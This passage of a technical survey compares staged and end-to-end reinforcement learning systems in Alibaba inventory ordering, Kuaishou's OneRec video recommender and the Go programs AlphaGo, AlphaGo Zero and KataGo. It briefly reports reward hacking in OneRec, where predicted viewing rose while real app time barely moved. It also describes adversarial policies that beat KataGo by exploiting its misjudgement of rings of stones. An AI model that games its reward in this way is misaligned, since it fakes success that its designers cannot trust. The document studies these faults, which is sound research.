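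DeepStock uses a training method called DDPG, which trains a critic to guide the policy. The table gives each version's stockout rate and turnover time relative to DDPG with both parts of the structure, the combination Alibaba deployed. Positive numbers are worse.

| Structure | Trained with DDPG | Trained with Amazon's method |
|---|---|---|
| None | +10.10 points, +6.13 days | +2.10 points, −1.25 days |
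| Stock target only | +6.03 points, +6.46 days | +2.18 points, −2.81 days |
| Demand coefficients only | +4.41 points, −0.41 days | +1.74 points, +3.80 days |
| Both | Reference | +1.91 points, +0.23 days |

Alibaba treats one percentage point of stockouts as roughly equal to two days of turnover. By that measure, plain DDPG was about 26 days worse than the deployed version, while a plain network trained with Amazon's method was only about 3 days worse. The large gain in the first column is therefore mostly due to how badly DDPG did without help, and does not show that every plain policy orders badly.

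With Amazon's method, the target alone improved the combined result by about 1.4 days, but the demand coefficients made it worse, with or without the target. These figures come from one round of internal tests, so small differences may be due to chance. The researchers gave each version only ten hyperparameter trials because one DDPG trial took about 24 hours, and they acknowledge that more trials might have narrowed the gap between DDPG with and without the structure. An engineer could reasonably want a readable target even without a performance gain, but the paper does not test whether having one helps people find faults faster.

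### The pilot and the rollout

In July 2024, Alibaba tried the structured policy on 10% of the imported products it sells on Tmall, its online shopping platform. Xie and colleagues compared how these products and the other 90% changed after the switch. Relative to the others, the pilot products' stockout rate fell by 0.83% and their turnover time fell by 9.53 days.

The researchers say that Alibaba "cherry-picked" problem products with a lot of room for improvement, which probably exaggerates the policy's general benefit. Unusually high stock tends to fall towards normal anyway as the excess sells. Comparing changes between groups removes anything that affects both equally, such as a seasonal fall in demand, but not a recovery that only the problem products would have made without the policy.

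In April 2025, Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. That left too few products on the old systems for a similar comparison, so the researchers simulated what those systems would have done that month, using the actual delivery times and ordering intervals. Average turnover under the policy was 1 day shorter than in the simulation for imported products and 2 days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. Among domestic products, the improvement was greatest for the best sellers, at 4.04 days, compared with 0.64 days for the slowest.

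This result covers ordinary products, so it is a better guide than the pilot to the policy's general effect. But it compares real results for the new policy with simulated results for the old systems. If the simulator overestimates the old systems' stock by one day, the new policy appears to save one day more than it really does. Running the new policy through the same simulator and comparing the simulated and real results would help measure such errors, but Xie and colleagues report no such check.

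Alibaba's comparison was also not purely between one policy and two stages, because its old systems included earlier reinforcement learning policies as well as forecast-then-optimise systems. The staged systems for domestic products used a simpler search for the best order than those for imported products, which the researchers say partly explains why the gain was larger for domestic products. Amazon's randomised trial was smaller, but it is better evidence that a learned policy can beat a staged system.

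### Staff and retraining

Alibaba had used reinforcement learning for some products since 2020, but it kept many others on staged systems because those systems were easier to maintain. Each of its earlier learned policies worked only for a group of similar products. Best-sellers and slow sellers, for example, had different goals and demand patterns, and slow sellers had too little data to train on. Each group needed its own data preparation, networks and hyperparameter tuning.

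Those policies required a dedicated team of algorithm scientists, whereas a team of engineers with one or two scientists could maintain the staged systems. The policies needed retraining only every one or two months, but each round took a lot of work, partly because the inputs changed often.

DeepStock replaces the separate policies with one network for all products. Alibaba also automated the hyperparameter search and linked the reward to business goals that staff set in the ordering system. By October 2025, the policy controlled more than a million product-warehouse combinations. These changes should require less work than the earlier policies did, but Xie and colleagues do not report how many people now maintain the system, so it may still cost more than a staged one.

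Alibaba aims to retrain the network every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data. In July and August 2025, a period that included retraining, average turnover time for imported products was 20% shorter than a year earlier. The researchers had also heard that stockouts were not noticeably worse. However, they did not control for other changes between the two years, and individual orders could change a lot even if the average stayed stable.

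The financial gain is modest compared with the value of the stock. Assuming an average stock worth 5 billion yuan, Alibaba estimates that the rollout reduced it by 350 million yuan, which saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. This estimate does not subtract staff or computing costs.

### Rules and separate modules at Amazon

Maggiar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, try to make a policy predictable without giving it an explicit target. They argue that building a target into a policy would be fragile, because small changes in how the supply chain works could make it unsuitable. This objection applies less to DeepStock, whose network can learn to override the target. Their method instead uses general rules from inventory theory. For example, if a product has one more unit in stock, the policy should order less, but not by more than one unit. If q is the order and y is the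 stock, the rule is

−1 ≤ ∂q/∂y ≤ 0

During training, the program subtracts λ · max(0, v)² from the reward, where v is the amount by which the policy breaks a rule and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an extra unit of stock would raise the order by 0.5 units, v is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25λ.

A failure in their simulations shows why the rule matters. The researchers trained a policy without the penalty on data from 1,000 of the Ecuadorian grocer's products and tested it on later years. After the earthquake caused a surge in demand, the policy ordered more and more stock even though it already had far too much. When they plotted one product's order against its stock, they found that the policy ordered sensibly within the range of stock it had met in training, but its orders were essentially random beyond that range. A policy trained on the same products with the penalty did not keep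 adding to excess stock in this way.

The penalty mainly prevents rare but severe failures. Maggiar and colleagues trained 200 policies with it and 200 without it at each of several training set sizes. The penalty raised the median reward by 0.69% when the training set had 100 products and made no difference when it had 10,000. It applies only to situations that arise in training, so it does not guarantee sensible orders in other situations. The researchers say that business partners hesitate to adopt a policy that breaks simple rules, such as buying less when stock is high. The penalty makes the policy more likely to follow such rules, but each order still comes without an explanation.

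*Deep RL Dual Sourcing Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness* (Liu, Liu and Eisenach, 2025) keeps separate modules for a harder problem at Amazon. Its policy orders from both a fast supplier and a slower, cheaper one. A separate network forecasts how much of each order will arrive and when, which makes the training simulator more realistic. Another network, the coordinator, forecasts a price for warehouse space, and the policy orders less when that price is high. Because the price is an intermediate output, engineers can check whether a warehouse overfilled because the coordinator forecast too low a price or because the policy failed to respond to it.

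Liu and colleagues tested the system on 52 weeks of past data under many different storage limits. Without a coordinator, stock exceeded the limit by 28.9% on average. The neural coordinator reduced this to 3.5% and lowered the reward by 0.3%. A conventional coordinator based on model predictive control reduced the excess to 13.3% and lowered the reward by 3.1%. The researchers credit the separate modules with improving performance, but they did not compare them with one network trained to do everything. They also report no trial in real warehouses.

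## Video recommendation: one generative model instead of retrieval and ranking

A video app has to choose a few videos for each viewer from a catalogue of up to billions. The usual system does this in stages, each passing a shorter list to the next. In 2025, the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou moved about a quarter of the traffic in its two main apps to OneRec, a single model that generates codes for the videos to show. Kuaishou reported that people spent more time in the apps and that the model cost about a tenth as much to run. Reinforcement learning was the last step in training OneRec and accounts for only part of the improvement.

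### Narrowing the catalogue in stages

*UNEX-RL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the four stages of a typical industrial system. Matching, also called retrieval, uses simple, fast models to pick candidates from tens of millions of items. Pre-ranking shortens the list, ranking scores the remaining items more precisely, and re-ranking makes the final selection. Engineers call the whole system a cascade. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming cascade in which more than 15 programs retrieve about 10,000 tracks for each request. A pre-ranker keeps 3,000 of them, and a ranker puts these in order.

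A simple ranking stage predicts several reactions to each item and adds them up, giving each a weight. Suppose it predicts a 10% chance of a like and 40 seconds of viewing for one video, and a 2% chance of a like and 50 seconds for another. If a like counts as much as 100 seconds of viewing, the second video ranks higher, 52 to 50. If a like counts as much as 200 seconds, the first ranks higher, 60 to 54.

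The candidate lists, predictions and weights are intermediate outputs. If a suitable video never reaches a viewer, an engineer can find the stage that dropped it and look up its score there. As with the captioning system's detector, the engineer may still not know why the score was low.

According to *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025), Kuaishou's cascade wasted its hardware. More than half of the computing resources went to storing and moving data. The largest ranking models used only 4.6% of their chips' arithmetic capacity in training and 11.2% in serving recommendations, compared with about 40% for large language models. Engineers also pursued hundreds of goals, set by the needs of viewers, video makers and the company, at different stages of the cascade. A fix at one stage often caused an unexpected problem at another, which led to another patch.

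Zhang and colleagues, most of whom also work at Kuaishou, agree that a slight change in an early stage can give later stages different candidates. But they kept the cascade and trained a separate policy for each stage to choose settings such as the ranking weights, giving all the policies the same reward. In a live test on a service with over 100 million users, this raised usage time by 0.558% compared with a single reinforcement learning policy. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a cascade without removing its intermediate outputs.

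### Coding each video as three tokens

Language models generate text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OneRec generates recommendations the same way, so each video needs a short code made of tokens. A separate network first summarises the video's images, text and speech as a long list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for videos that appeal to the same people.

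A procedure called residual quantisation then converts the summary into three tokens. It finds the closest of 8,192 reference points, records that point as the first token, and subtracts it from the summary. It then repeats this twice on what remains, using a new set of points each time. For example, suppose the summary is the single number 7.3 and the first reference points are 0, 5 and 10. The closest is 5, which leaves 2.3. If the next points are −2, 0 and 2, the closest is 2, which leaves 0.3 for the third token. The first token therefore gives the broad type of video, and the others add detail.

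OneRec takes a viewer's profile and viewing history, including a compressed record of up to 100,000 videos, and directly outputs the three-token code of a video to show. In pre-training, it learns to predict the codes of videos that the apps have already shown, using about 18 billion examples a day. This is close to imitation learning, because the old cascade chose those videos. The OneRec team says that a model trained only this way cannot do better than the cascade.

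### Reinforcement learning on generated videos

Reinforcement learning starts from the pre-trained model and runs alongside further training on real viewing sessions. The program selects 1% of the users in those sessions, and the model generates 512 videos for each of them. A separate neural network, the preference model, scores these videos without anyone watching them. Trained on past clicks, likes, viewing times and other reactions, it gives each combination of viewer and video a single score.

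The program then compares each score with the others for the same viewer. If rᵢ is the score of video i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of that viewer's 512 scores. Training makes videos with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.

Suppose a group has only four videos, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 give the same advantages. The method therefore discourages the lowest-scoring video in a group even if the viewer would probably enjoy it.

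The best-performing version of OneRec also uses a reward model after training, to select from the candidates OneRec generates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that this makes OneRec a retrieval stage again.

### More viewing at a lower cost

The OneRec team tested the system for a week on 5% of traffic in Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite, which have 400 million daily users. App stay time, the total time people spend in the app, rose by 0.54% in Kuaishou and 1.24% in Kuaishou Lite. The team treats a change of 0.1% as statistically significant. Without the final selection by the reward model, the generative model roughly matched the cascade on stay time, with gains of 0.01% and 0.06%, but likes, follows and comments fell by between 1.6% and 2.9%.

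The comparison also favoured OneRec because, at busy times, the old system saved computing power by showing leftover videos from earlier requests. OneRec came to handle about 25% of traffic by replacing this cached service. When the team compared it with a cascade that answered every request afresh, the gains fell to 0.20% and 0.55%. More than half of the original gain therefore came from replacing out-of-date recommendations. Kuaishou could have done that with the cascade, but it would have needed substantially more computing power.

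The cost saving is much larger than the gain in viewing. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, OneRec's operating cost is 10.6% of the old pipeline's. A single large model moves less data and does more arithmetic, so it uses 23.7% of the chips' capacity in training and 28.8% in service. The saving comes from merging the stages and careful engineering, and does not depend on reinforcement learning. All these figures come from the company itself.

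### How much reinforcement learning added

The team also compared OneRec with and without reinforcement learning. In the first tests, the reward was the predicted chance that the viewer would watch the video. The table shows the change in app stay time relative to Kuaishou's existing system.

| Candidates generated per request | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
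| 32 | −0.10% | +0.39% |
| 128 | +1.11% | +1.49% |
| 512 | +1.66% | +1.75% |

Reinforcement learning helped most when the model generated few candidates. With 512 candidates, the number Kuaishou uses in production, it added only 0.09 percentage points and slightly reduced watch time. A large pool probably contains good videos even if the model assigns them a lower probability.

Reinforcement learning with the full preference score did better, raising stay time by 0.26% in Kuaishou and 0.22% in Kuaishou Lite. These figures come from separate tests, so subtracting them from the headline gains would not give the architecture's exact contribution. But they suggest that reinforcement learning added a few tenths of a percent, while the new architecture cut costs and allowed one model to match the cascade.

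### Repairing behaviour by changing the reward

When engineers want a cascade to show less of a certain kind of video, they usually add a rule at one stage, but other stages may work against it. The OneRec team argues that changing the reward is cleaner because the whole model then trains towards the new goal. Its example is content farms, which are accounts that mostly post recycled clips of uneven quality. Without a filter on its output, OneRec showed many more of these videos.

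The team set a target share for content-farm videos. When the videos exceeded that share, the program multiplied their preference scores by a factor α between 0 and 1 during training. This reduced their exposure by 9.59%, while watch time and app stay time remained stable.

Suppose the video with a score of 0.6 in the earlier example comes from a content farm and α is 0.5. Its score falls to 0.3 and its advantage falls from 1.41 to −0.30. The advantages of the two videos that scored 0.4 rise from 0 to 0.90, although their scores have not changed. If all of a viewer's candidates came from content farms, α would cancel out of the formula and the penalty would have no effect.

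The *OneRec Technical Report* describes such precise control as "fundamentally unavailable in traditional recommendation systems", but the experiment does not establish this. Engineers could also multiply a score by α in a cascade's ranking stage, and the team did not compare the two methods. They also did not report which videos replaced the content-farm ones, or whether likes and comments changed. The repair works by retraining the whole model, and it relies on a separate method of recognising content-farm videos.

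### Invalid codes and conflicting measures

Reinforcement learning also caused OneRec to generate many invalid codes. After this training, more than half of the codes it generated matched no video. Invalid codes are possible because three tokens with 8,192 options each allow about 550 billion codes, far more than there are videos. The team attributes the problem to negative advantages, which make a video less likely during training. Most of the lost probability goes to whichever output is already most likely, and some valid codes become as unlikely as invalid ones.

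The team added a format reward to reduce invalid codes. From 128 generated codes, the program selected five, gave the valid ones an advantage of 1 and ignored the rest. When it selected the five most likely codes, all five were soon valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. The model had apparently learned to produce valid codes only at the top of the list. Selecting five codes at random raised overall validity to 95%, and the format reward also increased app stay time by 0.13%. Gryphon-v2, the music recommender, prevents invalid codes with an ordinary program that allows only tokens leading to a track in the catalogue.

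Reinforcement learning improved some measures and worsened others. When the reward was the predicted chance of viewing and the model generated 128 candidates, it increased the gain in app stay time from 1.11% to 1.49%, but the drop in videos viewed also grew, from 12.75% to 15.06%. In another test, the team generated the training candidates with the latest version of the model instead of the pre-trained one. The predicted chance of viewing rose by 5.61%, but app stay time rose by only 0.04%. The team attributes this to slight reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward without achieving what its designers wanted.

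The team's next report, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), introduces a reward based on real viewers' reactions and an architecture that needs 94% less computation. The reward compares how long someone watched a video with how long they watched earlier videos of similar length, so long videos don't score higher just for being long. For example, if a viewer watches a video for 40 seconds and watched eight out of ten similar videos for 40 seconds or less, the new video scores 0.8. Videos in the top quarter of scores get an advantage of 1, those that viewers explicitly dislike get −1, and the rest get 0.

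The next table gives results from Kuaishou's main app, relative to the first OneRec. All three versions use the new architecture, so only the differences between the columns show the effect of the reward.

| Measure | Preference model | Viewer feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stay time | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
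| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

The preference model, which combines many kinds of reaction, strongly increased likes, follows and comments. Viewer feedback, which depends mainly on viewing time, increased these reactions much less. The team concludes that viewer feedback favours app stay time, but the difference in stay time was 0.03 percentage points, less than the 0.1% the team had earlier called significant.

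The results also depended on the training data. In an earlier test of the viewer-feedback reward, comments fell by 5.0% when the team trained a model only on videos that the old cascade had chosen. They rose by 6.4% when the training data included OneRec's own recommendations.

A more serious problem appeared when OneRec-V2 handled all requests from a small test group. Views of cold-start videos, which are new and have little viewing data, fell by 44.7% in Kuaishou and 36.7% in Kuaishou Lite. App stay time and likes rose in both apps, so those measures alone would not have revealed the problem. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* calls it a critical challenge but does not identify the cause. It may have happened because a video can earn a reward only after the app has shown it, and the reward had no term to encourage new videos.

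### Better at the top of the list, worse further down

Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a shopper's next item less likely to appear in a long list of recommendations, a loss engineers could miss if they check only the first few. They trained models on five public datasets of Amazon reviews, first to predict each shopper's next item and then with reinforcement learning. On the office-products dataset, reinforcement learning raised the share of cases in which the next item was among the first 10 results from 15.97% to 16.41%, but lowered the share in which it was among the first 500 from 52.84% to 47.69%. On the other four datasets, the share for the first 500 fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

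The problem arises because the data records only one next item for each shopper, so training treats every other candidate as wrong. Suppose a model suggests black ink to many people who own printers. Each time one of them chooses something else, training makes the model less likely to suggest black ink. Because the same network serves everyone, the model also becomes less likely to suggest black ink to similar shoppers who would have chosen it.

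Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the training signal. When they kept only the positive advantages, both the loss and the gain at the top disappeared. When they kept only the negative advantages, the share of next items in the first 500 fell by 19 to 21 percentage points. They could also predict which items were most at risk before reinforcement learning by adding up the advantages each item would receive. Like the DIII-D researchers, they traced the fault to the training without any intermediate outputs to inspect.

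To fix this, they penalised changes in the relative scores of 16 items the model had not proposed for that shopper. On office products, the penalty recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost and kept the gain at the top. It resembles Tang and Berseth's penalty on unwanted changes.

OneRec may have less of this fault. Its preference model scores every candidate, so a good video does not count as wrong just because the viewer watched something else. But the advantage formula discourages any video that scores below the group's average, and the best version of OneRec relies on a list of 512 candidates. Chen and colleagues tested catalogues of no more than 18,357 items and did not run a trial with real users.

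### Replacing the cascade without reinforcement learning

Gryphon-v2 shows that engineers can merge the stages without reinforcement learning. Lipkina and colleagues tested it on Yandex Music, where it replaced the entire cascade for 8% of eligible users. The model processes a listener's history once. One part then generates up to 1,200 candidate tracks, and another predicts several scores for each track and combines them with fixed weights. The second part learned by copying the scores of a larger model that needed too much computation to run for every listener.

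Compared with the cascade, Gryphon-v2 increased the number of people who listened for at least seven minutes a day by 1.41% and total listening time by 1.62%. The proportion of unfinished tracks fell by 9.65%, and response times were similar. Lipkina and colleagues did not compare their method with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear which works better. They also did not measure the variety of artists or the exposure of little-known tracks, so Gryphon-v2 could have an undetected problem like OneRec-V2's.

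Gryphon-v2 keeps some readable outputs inside the single model, much as DeepStock keeps a stock target. If a suitable track does not appear, an engineer can check whether the model failed to generate it or gave it a low score. The parts that generate and rank tracks share the network that processes the listener's history, so training one could affect the other. Adding the ranking part had little effect on generation. The first 1,000 candidates included 86.15% of the tracks that listeners went on to enjoy, compared with 86.43% for a model without the ranking part, a difference within the normal variation between training runs.

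### Finding out why a video appeared

With a cascade, an auditor who has the logs can find which program retrieved a video, what reactions the ranker predicted and which rules applied. With OneRec, the auditor can look at the viewer's history, the generated codes and the reward model's scores. These show whether the reward model selected a video to which OneRec had assigned a low probability, but not why OneRec generated it.

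A change to the reward can also be hard to detect afterwards. If engineers demote content-farm videos by adding a rule to a cascade, the log can record when the rule applied. A penalty during training instead alters the model's weights and leaves no separate record in any one recommendation, so the auditor would need the history of reward changes as well as the logs.

OneRec does provide one new piece of evidence, the probability that it will show a particular video. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* says that OneRec can record this probability, but the old pipeline was too complex to provide it. An auditor could change only the age in a viewer's profile and measure how much the probability changes. The auditor could also remove a past video from the history and run the model again, as with the promotion in the stock-ordering example. Removing one video may miss the influence of a group of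 similar videos. Running the model again also requires a saved copy of the exact version, because OneRec trains on live data and Gryphon-v2 receives an update every ten minutes.

The codes may offer some clues about viewers' tastes. *Pctx* (2025) studies a recommender that gives the same item different codes for different tastes. A language model described the taste behind each code and then judged which description best fitted a user's history. Its choice often matched the recommender's top-ranked code. But the test covered only 25 items per dataset and relied on a language model both to write and to judge the descriptions.

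Another approach is to have the recommender generate a written explanation. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *PushDualGen* that the reasoning of generative recommenders is hard to trace, which hinders their deployment. Their system, which helps choose videos for Kuaishou's phone notifications, generates a video's code and can then generate a short text meant to explain it. In a live test, the rate at which users disliked the videos fell from 0.053% to 0.033%. However, the text cannot have influenced the choice of code, because it is generated afterwards. It also does not explain the final recommendation, because the live system uses the generated codes as only one input to a separate search for videos.

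Some recommenders write out their reasoning before choosing an item, so the text can at least affect the choice. Lin and colleagues found this too resource-intensive for notifications. Zhu, Di and colleagues (2026) also point out in *From Interests to Semantic IDs* that the usual reward depends only on the chosen item. Two very different explanations that lead to the same item earn the same reward, so training does not favour the more accurate one.

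## Go: a superhuman network with a fault that retraining did not remove

Go is a board game where two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo chose moves using several separately trained parts and search. A year later, AlphaGo Zero merged most of those parts into one network and played far better. KataGo, an open-source program of the same kind, is also much stronger than any human. But researchers trained an otherwise weak opponent that beats it almost every time by exploiting a mistake in how it judges circular groups of stones. Retraining has stopped particular versions of this attack, but new versions have succeeded.

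### The parts of AlphaGo

A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. AlphaGo had to select which moves to consider and judge positions without playing every line to the end.

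In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions from games played on an online server. It predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time with input features that programmers had designed, and 55.7% with only the board and the recent moves. A much simpler playout policy, based on small patterns of stones, predicted the expert's move only 24.2% of the time. But it took 2 microseconds to choose a move instead of 3 milliseconds, so it could quickly play a position through to the end of the game.

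The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve a copy of the policy network. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and eventually beat the original in more than 80% of games. The researchers used its games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The original network, trained on human moves, still worked better than the copy for proposing moves during the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a wider range of good moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the best one.

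Monte Carlo tree search combined the parts. It repeatedly follows promising moves to a new position, evaluates that position, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. AlphaGo's evaluation was

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one fast playout. With λ = 0.5, an estimate of 0.6 and a lost playout give a combined value of −0.2. This equal weighting won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two. The full program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil.

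Engineers could inspect the output of each of these parts. For one move in an informal game against Fan Hui, the researchers plotted the value network's estimates, the playout results, the policy network's probabilities and the search's predicted sequence of moves. If the value network's estimate for a position differed sharply from the playout results, an engineer would know that at least one of them was wrong.

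### Merging the parts into one network

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues present in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, uses a single network that outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its only input is the positions of the stones, now and over the last few moves. DeepMind (2017) explains that AlphaGo Zero uses no playouts, hand-made features or human games, and that it learns by playing against itself, starting from completely random play.

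The tree search stayed outside the network. The system is therefore end-to-end only from the board to the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win, and the search makes the final choice. At each step, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term steers the search towards moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

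Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays games against itself, running 1,600 search steps before each move.
2. For each position, it records the search probabilities π, which are higher for moves that the search tried more often.
3. When the game ends, it records the winner as z, which is 1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
4. It adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities p closer to π and its estimate v closer to z, then uses the new network for more games.

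The adjustment reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where a ranges over the possible moves, θ stands for the network's weights, and the last term discourages large weights. Suppose there are only two moves. The network gives each a probability of 0.5 and estimates v = 0.6, but the search prefers the first move by 0.8 to 0.2 and the player wins. Ignoring the last term, the loss is 0.16 + 0.69 = 0.85. If the network changed its probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss would fall to 0.69.

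The method works because the search usually finds much stronger moves than the network does alone. The network learns to copy the search, which makes the next search stronger. This resembles imitation learning, except that the search being copied improves along with the network, and the result of each game provides a separate check.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It used four specialised chips, compared with 48 for the older program. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and type of network but also used human games and hand-made features.

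### What the merger contributed

The 100–0 result does not show how much merging the networks helped, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network architecture and a new training method. Silver and colleagues separated the effects of merging and architecture by training four designs on the same set of self-play games. Two designs had separate networks for moves and values, and two had a combined network. Within each pair, one used AlphaGo's older architecture and the other used a residual architecture, in which shortcuts carry information past groups of layers.

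Silver and colleagues measured playing strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The residual architecture added more than 600 points, and combining the networks added about 600 more. Either gain alone corresponds to winning roughly 97% of games. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners. They attribute its advantage partly to faster computation, but mainly to using what the network learns about a position for both tasks.

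These comparisons give unusually direct evidence for merging parts, because the training data and the search were the same in each. They do not measure the effect of removing the playouts or the human games. Search also remained important. The 40-day version's network scored 3,055 points when it played its most probable move without searching, compared with 5,185 for the full program. The original AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui scored slightly more than the network alone, at 3,144. In *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a reimplementation of the later AlphaZero program, doubling the search after training still added about 200 points.

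An engineer can still read which moves AlphaGo Zero examined and how it evaluated the resulting positions. But every evaluation now comes from the same network, and there are no playouts to check it against. If the network consistently misjudges a kind of position, the search may concentrate on the wrong moves.

### Training an opponent to find faults

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such a mistake in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses the same training loop and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, with some additions, including hand-made input features. The researchers trained a second network, the attacker, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker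 trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by inducing KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used in training. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the outcome, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. With the rule, KataGo stayed nearly as strong, winning 456 of 1,000 games against its unmodified version, but it kept playing in games that it had clearly won or lost.

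This was a successful local repair, but KataGo had another fault. When the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program, it learned to capture large circular groups of stones. It also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

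With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching ten million steps takes more than an hour per move on expensive home computers. The attacker searched only 600 steps per move, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server. It beats KataGo only because its strategy leads to positions that KataGo misjudges. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the fault before.

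People can copy the strategy without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other players have since used circular attacks against several more, so the fault is not limited to one set of weights. The trained attacker did less well against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

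### What KataGo misjudges

In a typical game, the attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere and does not make the moves that would easily save it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

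David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that information about a group's liberties may spread through the network from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round to where it began, and the network may count the same liberties again. If it counted four liberties three times, for example, the ring would seem as safe as a group with twelve. This is a plausible but unproven explanation of why the ring matters.

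Because the search is separate from the network, Wang and colleagues could test whether more search would correct the mistake. They took ten positions in which KataGo had played a losing move after 1,600 search steps. With 500,000 steps, it chose a winning move in eight of them. More search helps, but the attacker learned to set traps that take longer to close. In five positions from games against a KataGo that searched a million steps per move, even a billion steps did not produce a correct move. The main fault is in the network, and search only partly compensates for it.

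The researchers then looked inside the network, comparing pairs of nearly identical boards in which one had a complete ring and the other a broken one. The boards in one pair differed only in the colour of a single stone. This difference did not affect any group's liberties, which groups were safe, who was winning or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

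The researchers compared the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. Two or three of these channels differed strongly between the boards, across the whole grid. The same channels differed when the researchers gave one circular position to both the original network and a version retrained on such positions. As a check, they compared two boards on which the ring was already broken and found nothing unusual in those channels.

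These channels in layer 26 clearly respond to rings, but they may only show the result of an earlier error. Across all channels, the original and retrained networks began to diverge noticeably around layer 16, and more strongly around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues suggest making targeted changes at layer 26, but they do not report correcting KataGo's play by altering these channels.

### Three attempts to retrain the fault away

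In December 2022, Wu began adding circular positions to KataGo's training. About 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions he had selected, including similar groups with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games against it with search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the new KataGo at 4,096 search steps, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different part of the board.

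Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. The next table shows how often attackers trained against each network beat it. A dash means this comparison has no figure for that amount of search.

| Network | 4,096 search steps | 65,536 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the repair, 2022 | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
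| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Different architecture | – | 78% |

The higher figures for May 2024 come from a different attacker, so they do not show that KataGo had become worse at defending itself. In February 2024, Wu had added positions from two of the researchers' attacks to KataGo's training. One attacker's win rate at 4,096 steps then fell from 65% to 3%, so the retraining worked against that attack. The new attacker won by getting KataGo to form a larger, more elongated ring. Training it from an existing attacker took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one graphics processor of a particular type). Including the existing attacker's training, this was about 9% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

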